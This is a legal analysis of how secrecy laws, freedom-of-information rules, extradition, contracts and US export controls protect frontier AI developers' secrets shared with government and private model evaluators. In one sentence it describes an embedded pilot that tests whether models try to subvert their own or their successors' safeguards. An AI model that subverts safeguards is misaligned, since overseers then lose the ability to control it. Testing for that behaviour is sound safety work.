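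Article 78 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers more people. Everyone involved in applying the law, including national authorities and any outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model, must keep trade secrets, source code, classified information and other confidential information secret. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, subject to conditions.

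Neither article sets a penalty for the person who leaks. The AI Act's fines are mainly for companies that break its rules on AI systems and models. The Commission can discipline its own officials, and its heaviest sanction is dismissal, sometimes with a reduced pension. It cannot impose these sanctions on an outside expert, but it can end the contract and claim damages.

Criminal punishment is therefore up to the member states, whose laws differ. In Germany, a European official who reveals a company's secret without authority faces up to one year in prison, or two if they did it for money. EU officials have immunity for acts in their official capacity, so a national prosecutor may need the Commission to waive it. Selling secrets would hardly count as an official act, but a careless remark at a technical meeting would be harder to classify.

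A company can also claim damages from the EU itself. In the best-known precedent, *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the harm an informant suffered after it failed to protect his identity. A developer could use the same principle if the AI Office handled the developer's secrets carelessly, and the EU would be much better able to pay than an individual official.

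### Japan and Singapore

Japan's National Public Service Act forbids civil servants to reveal secrets they learn at work, during or after their service. The maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. In 1977 the Supreme Court defined such a secret as a fact that is not publicly known and genuinely deserves protection. A foreign developer's unreleased model should meet that definition, so the Act appears to protect companies as well as the state.

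Japan's AI institute operates within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, whose own employees are not national civil servants. Officials on loan from a ministry remain under the civil service law, while the agency's own statute and staff rules bind its employees. Japan has harsher laws for information that the government has formally designated as secret. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for security secrets under a 2013 law and five years for economic security information under a 2024 law. A company's secret would not be covered merely because the company wanted it kept confidential.

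Singapore's Official Secrets Act is broader than Britain's. It covers information that people obtain through a government post or contract, or that an official entrusts to them in confidence. Prosecutors need not prove damage, and the maximum penalty for an ordinary leak is two years in prison and a fine of 2,000 Singapore dollars. In 1994 a court fined five people, including two journalists, over the early publication of an economic growth estimate. A British official who leaked the same estimate would not necessarily have committed an offence under the 1989 Act.

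This breadth matters because Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. Its researchers do not hold ordinary government posts, but the Act could still cover material, including a foreign developer's secrets, that reached them under a government contract or from an official in confidence. If a developer gave material to the university without government involvement, the researchers' duty would come mainly from their contracts.

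### When the public asks for the records

Secrecy laws punish unauthorised disclosure, but freedom of information laws can require a government to disclose information. Anyone, including a rival developer, may make a request under the American and British laws. Governments have used several exemptions to refuse requests about AI.

The clearest American example is a lawsuit over the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the non-profit sued four government bodies, including the Commerce Department, on 1 September 2026 after requesting the framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government agreed that month to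 produce documents but declined on 30 October to release the key ones.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld the messages on grounds of national security and under a cybersecurity statute that restricts disclosure. It also claimed that the names were confidential business information because it had derived them from companies' customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in the documents it reviewed. If a court accepts them, the public may be unable to learn who has access to an unreleased model.

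American agencies can often choose to release records that are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but when the exemption is for confidential business information, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) usually makes release a crime. The Justice Department's manual discourages prosecution under section 1905 when an employee released records in a good-faith attempt to comply with FOIA. An honest mistake by a CAISI records officer could therefore expose a developer's secrets without anyone facing charges.

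Material from a partner institute is more exposed to disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts American agencies' internal deliberations, but a federal appeals court held in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017) that this exemption did not cover the FBI's requests to foreign governments, so CAISI could not safely rely on it for emails with AISI. The business exemption would cover a developer's secrets in those emails but probably not AISI's own pathogen questions, which are not commercial. Congress lets the Defense and Energy Departments withhold certain unclassified information they receive from foreign governments, but it has not given that power to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The best way for CAISI to protect hazardous British questions may be to have them classified, but that would limit who could work on them.

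British law suits joint testing better. Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts confidential information obtained from another state, and information whose release would harm relations with one, unless the public interest favours disclosure. A tribunal judgment on Open Court Data records that the Information Commissioner, who regulates these requests, accepted a public body's use of the foreign relations exemption. The requester appealed in August 2025.

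Other exemptions protect companies. Section 41 covers information given to the government in confidence, and section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial interests. In June 2026 the Commissioner's office (ICO) relied partly on section 41 when it upheld the Home Office's refusal of a request about the evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum claims (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The ICO likewise allowed the science department to withhold material about meetings with Amazon, partly on commercial grounds (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025).

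Section 41 covers only information that the government obtained from someone else, so it could protect a developer's technical documents but not AISI's own findings about the model. To withhold those findings, AISI would need to use the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, and officials must weigh the public interest for both. In January 2026, the minister declined to list the models AISI had tested, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", which correspond to those two exemptions, in an answer on Parallel Parliament.

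A foreign developer cannot assume that the government will maintain an initial refusal to release information. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerned a request about the 2024 general election that the department had refused on national security grounds. The ICO did not uphold the complaint, but the department released some of the material during the investigation.

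The EU's access rules protect both commercial interests and international relations, but an overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat only the protection for commercial interests. Japan's law also protects information that companies supply voluntarily on a reasonable condition of secrecy. Singapore has no general freedom of information law, so a developer need not worry about access requests there.

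### A tester seconded from London to Washington

Suppose AISI sends one of its civil servants, a British citizen who stays on the British payroll, to work at CAISI for a year. In Washington, the tester examines an unreleased OpenAI model, learns of an unpatched weakness and reads CAISI's unpublished results.

An AISI tester seconded to CAISI in Washington is still a Crown servant, so the Official Secrets Act still applies. CAISI's results are confidential information from another state, and so are OpenAI's secrets if CAISI supplied them. Those secrets may therefore have more protection under the Act than if OpenAI had given them directly to AISI in London. A defence lawyer could argue that the tester learned the information as CAISI's guest and not as a Crown servant, but the tester was there only because of the British job. If the tester leaked a secret for a foreign government, the 14-year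 trade secret offence could also apply, because the tester is a British national who possessed the secret.

American law is weaker in one respect. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) would not bind a foreign tester working alongside CAISI staff, because the tester is not a federal employee. CAISI would need a signed confidentiality agreement, which could support a civil claim but not a criminal charge under the Act. Espionage and theft laws, and the trade secret laws that cover private citizens, would still apply on American soil.

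The two governments could also give the tester conflicting instructions. If a manager in London asks for a report on the weakness, British law would normally let the tester write it as part of their official duties. CAISI's terms might forbid it, and if the information were classified, sending it without American permission could be a crime in the United States. The published summary of the 2024 MoU mentions staff exchanges but not which instructions would prevail. The secondment agreement should settle this before the tester starts.

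The tester's nationality could change the outcome. If the tester were Indian, the UK Official Secrets Act would apply in Washington for as long as they worked for AISI. If they resigned there and then leaked, the Act would probably no longer apply to them, because they would be neither a Crown servant nor a British citizen. The US Trade Secrets Act would never have applied. The developer could rely only on contracts and the general criminal law.

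In the opposite case, a CAISI employee on loan to London would probably count as a government contractor under the British Act and could face prosecution for a leak in Britain. Once back in the United States, an American would be outside that Act, but the Trade Secrets Act would still cover any company secrets learned through the federal job. The two statutes therefore cover an American visitor to London fairly well, while a foreign member of AISI's staff in Washington can escape both by resigning.

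### Who faces which penalty

| Evaluator | Law | Does it protect a foreign company's secret? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI employee | Trade Secrets Act | Yes | One year in prison, a fine and loss of the job |
| AISI civil servant | Official Secrets Act 1989 | Only in some cases, such as when another state supplied it or it would help criminals | Two years |
| Contractor or visiting researcher at AISI | Official Secrets Act 1989; abroad, only if a British citizen | As for a civil servant | Two years |
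| Anyone leaking for a foreign power | National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Yes, with limits on acts abroad | 14 years |
| Anyone leaking restricted British information for a foreign power | National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Only if Britain restricts access for its own safety or interests | Life |
| EU AI Office official | Article 339 and staff rules | Yes | Dismissal and a reduced pension; prison only under national law |
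| Outside expert working for the AI Office | Article 78 of the AI Act | Yes | None in the Act; national law and contract apply |
| Japanese civil servant | National Public Service Act | Probably | One year or 500,000 yen |
| Singaporean official or government contractor | Official Secrets Act | Yes, if obtained through the post or contract | Two years and 2,000 Singapore dollars |
| British tester seconded to CAISI | Official Secrets Act 1989; not the Trade Secrets Act | Yes, if CAISI supplied it | Two years |
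| Private evaluator working only for a developer | Usually contract, plus general criminal law | Yes, under the contract | Damages for breach of contract |

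## Prosecuting or suing an evaluator in another country

Suppose an American developer shows AISI the design of a safeguard for an unreleased model, and a British consultant on contract to AISI sells the design to a rival company without leaving London. Britain could prosecute under its secrecy laws if the leak was likely to help criminals, but British prosecutors would decide whether to do so. The developer and the American government could themselves try a criminal charge in the United States, a civil claim in either country, or cutting off the consultant's access.

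### An American criminal charge

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the leaker meant to use the secret for someone else's economic benefit and intended or knew that this would injure its owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and applies when the leaker intends or knows that the leak will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Selling a safeguard design to a rival fits the theft offence. A consultant who posted the design online to embarrass the developer might commit neither, because no one would profit.

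American criminal laws normally apply only within the country, but Congress extended the Act to some conduct abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Applicability to conduct outside the United States* (2011), the Act applies if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States". The Justice Department's *Extraterritoriality* explains that these conditions are meant to ensure "some nexus" with the country.

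The British consultant is not an American citizen or permanent resident, so prosecutors need an act on American soil. The text does not require the consultant to have done it personally, so a buyer's payment from a New York bank might be enough. Logging in to the developer's American servers is less likely to qualify. If the consultant had permission to read the design and decided to sell it only later, the download was not a step in the crime. A sale in London to a French buyer might involve no act on American soil if AISI already held the document.

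### Extradition and the mirror image

Even a valid charge achieves little while the consultant stays in London, unless Britain agrees to extradite. The extradition treaty the two countries signed in 2003 covers conduct that both can punish with a year or more in prison, and neither may refuse because the suspect is its own citizen. British courts apply the requirement that both countries punish the conduct, known as dual criminality, through section 137 of the Extradition Act 2003, which has separate tests for conduct inside and outside the country requesting extradition.

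The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2025), resembles the consultant's. American prosecutors accused Joseph El-Khouri, a British and Lebanese national living in Britain, of paying for confidential information about mergers involving American companies, allegedly leaked by analysts at the London offices of two investment banks. He allegedly made nearly $2 million by trading on it through a British broker. His only alleged act in the United States was paying for a middleman's hotel room in New York.

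The lower courts approved the extradition because the trading was likely to have affected American markets. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that conduct occurs where the suspect physically acted, not where its effects appeared. If the suspect acted in the requesting country, a British court asks whether the acts would be a crime if done in Britain. If the suspect acted elsewhere, the court must imagine a "mirror image" of the facts, with the two countries swapped, and ask whether British law would make the conduct a crime.

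El-Khouri's mirror image was a person in the United States who traded there on secrets about British companies. According to Wiss-Carline (2026), in *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America [2025] UKSC 3*, the extradition failed because British insider dealing law does not cover such a person. This was so even though both sides agreed that El-Khouri's actual conduct, in London, could amount to a British crime. The judges reasoned that Britain should allow other states "the jurisdiction which we claim for ourselves but no more".

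The treaty is slightly broader because it lets a government choose to extradite for conduct abroad that its own law would not reach. But British judges apply the Act, and section 137 does not include that option.

The United States can have the consultant extradited only if English law makes the reverse a crime, so that someone in San Francisco who sold a British developer's safeguard design could be sentenced to at least a year in prison.

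### Whether any English offence fits

English law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. The usual authority is *Oxford v Moss* (1978), in which a Liverpool student got hold of an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and return it. The court held that the student had not stolen the information on the paper, because confidential information is not property that can be stolen.

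However, the House of Lords decided in *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008) that courts should compare the alleged conduct with British law without matching the two countries' offences element by element. Any British crime that fits the facts is enough, whatever its name.

The best candidate is fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison under the Fraud Act 2006. It applies to someone in a position where they are expected to protect, or not act against, another's financial interests, and who dishonestly abuses that position to make a gain or cause a loss. The gain or loss must be in money or other property, so the price of the design and the developer's lost sales both count. English courts have used the offence against a leaker, Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons. He published the payroll details of nearly 100,000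 colleagues out of spite and was sentenced to eight years in prison for fraud and related offences.

The consultant's lawyers would argue that only AISI relied on the consultant, and that their client had no relationship with the developer. A confidentiality agreement signed directly with the developer would weaken that argument, so developers have good reason to insist on one from each person who sees the design.

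Fraud also has wider territorial rules than insider dealing. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, English courts can try a fraud committed abroad if the resulting gain or loss occurs in England. If the countries were reversed, the loss would fall on a British developer, so an English court could hear the case, and the American request could succeed.

It could also fail if the developer hears of the sale early and replaces the safeguard before losing any business, because the mirror image would then contain no loss in England. Section 137 also limits the court to the conduct described in the extradition request, so American prosecutors would need to describe the loss in the request. All this is inferred from the statutes, which a court might read more narrowly.

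The Computer Misuse Act 1990 could be used against the consultant if they opened files without permission. The maximum sentence for basic unauthorised access is two years, and the Act covers offenders abroad who target computers in Britain. In 1999 the House of Lords considered an American Express employee in Florida who had a valid login but looked up accounts outside her work. The judges treated this as unauthorised access and allowed the extradition of her alleged accomplice. A consultant who opened folders unrelated to the assignment would be in a similar position, but the Act would not cover selling a document that AISI had asked them to read.

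The trade secrets offence in the National Security Act 2023 would fill the gap if the buyer was acting for a hostile government. In the reverse case, the offence would apply even to a leak in San Francisco because a British company holds the secret, and extradition would be fairly likely.

A British judge may still refuse extradition. Since 2013, courts have been able to block it when much of the conduct took place in Britain and a trial abroad would not serve the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court relied partly on this rule when it refused to send Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers, to the United States. The consultant, who did everything in London, could make the same argument.

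The process is also slow. A New York grand jury indicted El-Khouri in September 2019, and the UK Supreme Court gave judgment in February 2025. By then, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had investigated the same conduct and dropped the case for lack of evidence. A safeguard design would be worthless long before such a case ended.

American prosecutors may do better by waiting for the suspect to travel. They can keep an indictment secret until the suspect enters a country that will cooperate. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation, and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The risk of arrest deters many AI evaluators, who will want to attend meetings in California to advance their careers, but it has little effect on those content to stay at home.

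### Fines, damages and foreign judgments

An American court could also order the consultant to pay or to stop. Its orders have very different effects in London.

| American order | Effect on a person in London |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | None, because English courts do not collect it |
| Confiscation of the money from the sale | Possible if Britain acts on an American request |
| Compensation to the developer | Enforceable if the person was in the United States when the case began, or accepted the court's authority |
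| Compensation multiplied as a punishment | Not enforceable, and the bar may extend to the part that was true compensation |
| Injunction against further disclosure | No direct effect; the developer must ask an English judge for a new one |

The rule about fines is old. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a creditor, Huntington, had won a judgment in New York under a law that made company directors personally liable for debts if they had signed false statements about the company's capital. Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered the law a punishment. The US Supreme Court accepted that courts do not enforce another country's penal laws, but held that a law is penal in this sense only if it punishes an offence against the public. The New York law instead gave an injured person a remedy, so Huntington could enforce his judgment.

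The distinction follows from the limit on enforcement abroad. A fine is an act of state power, and a court that collected a foreign fine would be exercising that power for a foreign government. States can agree to collect each other's fines, as EU members do with many of them. The United States and Britain have no such general agreement, so a fine would stay unpaid until the consultant travelled or had money in America.

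Punitive damages fall between a fine and compensation. American trade secret law lets a judge double the award when the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a response to American competition law, forbids British courts to enforce judgments for multiplied damages. The American software company SAS Institute won a tripled award of about $79 million in North Carolina against a British firm, World Programming. An English judge refused to enforce the judgment in 2018, partly because of the Act. A developer that expects to collect in London should therefore ask an American court for compensation only.

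Since 2016, American trade secret owners have also been able to sue in federal court. In 2024, in Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, an appeals court held that the rule about an act in the United States also applies to these civil claims, and that Hytera's marketing at American trade shows was such an act. The court must still have personal jurisdiction over the defendant. A contract clause in which the evaluator accepts the jurisdiction of American courts usually meets this requirement. English courts also treat such a clause as acceptance of the American court's jurisdiction when the winner asks them to enforce the judgment.

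No treaty yet makes this automatic between the two countries. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 obliges its members to recognise many of each other's civil judgments. Its parties include the EU, Ukraine, Uruguay and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and most members of the Network outside Europe have not joined. An English judgment against a leaker who moved to Paris would benefit from the Convention, but one against a leaker who moved to Boston would depend on Massachusetts law. The Convention also excludes intellectual property, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers trade secrets, so a claim for breach of contract is safer.

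### Contracts, injunctions and arbitration

The consultant's contract is with AISI, so the developer may have no contract to enforce. English law lets a third party enforce a contract made for its benefit, but businesses routinely exclude this right, as Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* do for the software the company sells. If AISI's consultancy contracts also excluded it, the developer could still sue, but it would have to rely on the general duty of confidence, which English law imposes on anyone who receives information knowing it to be secret.

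When the consultant has signed directly with the developer, the contract may name Californian law, and an English court will normally apply that law. But choosing foreign law cannot remove British protection for whistleblowers. A contract term is void to the extent that it stops a worker making a disclosure protected by the Employment Rights Act 1996, such as a report to the right body that someone's safety is in danger.

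American law also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they report to federal, state or local officials or to lawyers. A tester in London who reported an American company's wrongdoing to a British minister could be protected under the British rule but not the American one.

An injunction is usually more useful than money, because a consultant probably can't pay for the damage. An English judge can order a suspected leaker to hand over copies and stay silent within hours, before the leaker can respond. A leaker who disobeys can be jailed for up to two years, and outsiders who know of the order and help to defeat it also risk punishment. The developer must act before the information spreads. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to keep banning newspapers from reporting *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer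 Peter Wright, because the book was already on sale abroad.

The same affair shows that a government is at a disadvantage to a company when it sues abroad. Wright lived in Australia, and Britain sued there to stop publication. Australia's High Court held in 1988 that it would not enforce a claim meant to protect another state's governmental interests. By that reasoning, Britain might be unable to sue a former AISI tester in Sydney over secret questions about pathogens, while an American developer could sue the same person over a safeguard design.

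Companies that expect a cross-border dispute often choose arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the case. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in about 170 states, including all nine countries in the Network, must enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as an invalid agreement or a conflict with public policy. Because the United States and Britain both belong, an award against the consultant is easier to enforce in London than an American judgment. Hearings are also usually private, which helps a developer suing over a secret avoid explaining it in open court.

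Arbitration binds only people who agreed to it. The rival that bought the design and a newspaper that received a copy did not, so the developer would still need a court to stop them.

### If the leaker is a civil servant

If the leaker were a permanent AISI employee, the criminal analysis would change very little, but the developer might also be able to sue the British government.

The government has no immunity from such a suit in England, where the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue it for breach of contract and many other wrongs. The developer would still have to show that the government was responsible. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable to the employees whose data Skelton had published, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An AISI employee who sold secrets for profit would probably be acting just as independently. The developer would need to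 prove that AISI itself was careless, or point to a promise that AISI would accept liability for what its staff did.

In an American court, Britain could claim state immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from suit, and its main exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. If the act took place abroad, it must have had a "direct effect" in America. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds and then put off repaying them. The judges considered the kind of act and treated the government's reasons as irrelevant.

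On that test, a confidentiality agreement between AISI and a developer looks commercial, since private evaluators sign the same kind of agreement. Britain would reply that testing for threats to national security is a task of government. The case might also depend on where the harm occurred. Argentina had been due to pay in New York, but American courts often hold that a company's financial loss at its American headquarters is not enough by itself. A developer can avoid the argument if the agreement contains a waiver of immunity or an arbitration clause, because American law treats both as exceptions to immunity, but a developer that gave access under a non-binding MoU will have neither.

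The developer could instead sue the civil servant personally. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), Somalis who alleged torture sued Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former Somali prime minister then living in Virginia. The Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act protects states, while older, judge-made rules govern the immunity of individual officials. Judges applying those rules give weight to the State Department's views. The State Department opposed immunity for Samantar, and the lower courts let the suit continue.

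Under those rules, an official's protection depends heavily on whether the act was official. Selling a secret for private gain is not an official act, but passing a developer's weaknesses to CAISI on a manager's instructions is, even if the developer had forbidden it. In the second case, Britain could ask the State Department to support immunity, and the developer would have a complaint against a government but probably no individual to sue.

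### If the leaker works for a private evaluator

A private evaluator's duties rest mainly on contract, as in OpenAI's recent agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Apollo Research and three other organisations would assess the company's work from the inside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Anyone who left with that knowledge could do at least as much damage as the consultant.

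Whether this contract crosses a border depends on which Apollo company signed it. Apollo's software terms name the seller as Apollo Research AI Ltd, an English company with a London address. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company, and it has since opened an office in San Francisco. The published accounts of the pilot name the assessor only as "Apollo Research", which could mean either company.

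If the English company signed, OpenAI has a foreign counterparty and would want a clause on courts or arbitration. If the American corporation signed, the contract is domestic, and the Economic Espionage Act covers that corporation's conduct anywhere in the world. Whichever company signed, a British researcher who returned to London and leaked would be an individual abroad, and extradition would again depend on whether equivalent conduct, with the countries reversed, would be a crime under UK law.

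The usual solution is to have each researcher sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, general terms that may not govern the assessors, require suppliers to bind their staff to confidentiality and to screen anyone handling OpenAI's data. Transluce, a non-profit with a parallel agreement, accepted stricter terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that its staff will work on site for six weeks and that OpenAI must approve each of them after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

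Ordinary commercial terms would protect a developer poorly. Apollo's software terms, which were written for customers and have no evident connection with the OpenAI pilot, require the parties to meet before either goes to court. They also exclude liability for lost profits, which would be a developer's main loss after a leak, and cap Apollo's liability at the fees paid. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, so a similar cap in its agreement would reduce the damages to zero. A developer needs an exception to these limits on liability for breaches of confidence, and the right to seek an injunction immediately.

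The agreements also have to specify which disclosures are allowed. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI has kept internal, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Rules like these reduce the chance that an honest but critical report leads to a lawsuit.

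Conversations are harder to regulate than reports. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Under both American and English law, an evaluator who obtains confidential information knowing that the person revealing it is breaking a duty may also be sued.

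*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote in an open letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, OpenAI could dismiss them within days and without persuading a judge.

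### Losing access

A developer can also act quickly against outside evaluators by closing their accounts, without needing a treaty, court or extradition. For an organisation whose work consists of testing unreleased models, losing access may be worse than a damages claim. Other developers are likely to hear about it, and a government institute would have to explain the loss to ministers.

The threat works much less well on individuals. Neither a consultant who plans to leave the field nor a leaker who is never identified loses anything they wanted to keep. A foreign intelligence service can also pay more than a career in testing would. Punishment may harm the wrong people too, because shutting out all of AISI over one consultant would end tests that protect the public. Approving people individually, as OpenAI does with Transluce, at least lets a developer exclude one person and keep working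 with the organisation.

Withdrawing access is also a poor sanction if the developer changes access for other reasons. AISI lost access in autumn 2026 after a White House request, with no suggestion of a leak. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". An evaluator that may lose access even if it behaves well is deterred less by the threat of losing it. It may also suspect that a developer citing confidentiality is responding to unwelcome findings.

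This sanction cannot be used against some evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, a company may object to a particular outside expert, but it may not refuse the Commission access because an earlier expert leaked information, and the Commission can fine it for refusing.

### Whether contracts and reputation are enough

There is a reasonable case that criminal enforcement matters little. Developers have the most to lose commercially, and they already rely on contracts when they give evaluators deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR, a non-profit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. An organisation like this depends on its reputation and has strong reason to protect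 it. By comparison, the attempt to extradite El-Khouri took more than five years and failed.

The argument is sound for organisations and for secrets whose loss hurts only the developer. It is weaker for an individual who has already decided to leave, has few assets, and may be selling to a buyer against whom no contract can be enforced. It also leaves out the victims of any crime that a leak makes possible. They have no contract with the evaluator, and the developer may prefer a quiet settlement to a public case. A prosecutor can act for the public, which no party to the contract has a duty to do.

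Developers can also protect themselves by showing evaluators less, in which case weak enforcement leads to poorer testing. OpenAI's narrow terms for Apollo may have other causes, such as the burden on its staff or a wish to control publicity. Still, a company that doubts it could pursue a leaker in London has one more reason to withhold its best evidence from evaluators there.

A change in British law would help more than a new treaty. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed making the misuse of trade secrets a crime, but Parliament never enacted such an offence. If it did, and if the offence covered people abroad who leak British companies' secrets, then leaking an American developer's secrets from Britain could also become extraditable. The consultant could then face extradition for selling the design, whether or not the developer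 had yet lost any money.

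## Export controls and government decisions on foreign access

The American government can forbid an American developer from showing a model to a foreign evaluator before any leak occurs. Because the developer is in the United States, officials can enforce the order without extradition or a foreign court. The Commerce Department used this power in June 2026, when it barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. In September the White House kept new models from British testers just by asking developers to hold them back.

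### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A developer can release this information by email, in conversation or by letting someone read it.

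| What happens | What the regulations call it |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a model's weights to AISI in London | Export to Britain |
| A developer shows source code to an Indian member of AISI's staff in San Francisco | Deemed export to India |
| AISI passes the weights to the Australian institute | Re-export to Australia |
| AISI shows the source code to an Indian colleague in London | Deemed re-export to India |
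| AISI gives the weights to a British contractor | In-country transfer |
| A tester in London sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers | Disputed |

Under the rule set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a release to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A release to an Indian researcher who later became a permanent resident of Britain would therefore count as an export to Britain. Because AISI recruits internationally, a developer would have to ask about each tester's citizenship and permanent residency to comply. Dealing only with AISI's American staff would not solve the problem, because the regulations also treat foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons.

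American export controls still apply to technology after it leaves the country. AISI might therefore need permission from the US government to send the Australian institute a controlled document from an American developer, although neither institute is American. The rules probably would not cover AISI's own test scores, but they probably would cover a report that reproduced the developer's design for a safeguard.

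An exporter needs a licence only if a control applies to the item and the destination. The regulations list controlled items by class, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added a class for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. BIS can also impose a control privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China.

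The regulations generally do not cover published technology and software, such as models whose weights anyone can download. The Network could therefore keep testing open models like Llama whatever Commerce decided about closed ones.

### Licences, penalties and friendly governments

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence. For an AI evaluator, it could name the staff who may see a model, limit their access to one building, forbid them to pass anything on and require them to delete their copies afterwards. The developer must tell the recipient in writing about the conditions that apply to it. A recipient that breaks a condition violates American law, even if it has never operated in the United States.

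The penalties are heavier than those for stealing trade secrets. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving wilfulness, Commerce can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $300,000 (adjusted upwards for inflation), whichever is greater. It can also issue a denial order, which bars the violator from dealing in American exports and forbids others to supply the violator with them.

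An exception in section 740.11 of the regulations lets exporters send many controlled items without a licence to cooperating governments' agencies for official use. These governments include those of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not Kenya. The EU's AI Office probably does not qualify either, because the exception is for national governments.

AISI fits the exception well because it is part of a government department. Singapore's institute is based at a university and fits less well, and a private evaluator such as Apollo Research does not fit at all. The exception excludes some sensitive classes of item, so its value would depend on how Commerce classified a model. If BIS published an ordinary control on advanced models, AISI might be able to keep testing them without a licence.

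The exception would not have helped in June 2026. Commerce relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which allows only the part of the exception that covers US government staff and agencies. The letter to Anthropic also required an individual licence for every destination, including friendly countries.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before that letter, President Trump signed an order that made early government access voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

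Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information. Nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying cut the limit from 90 days to 30.

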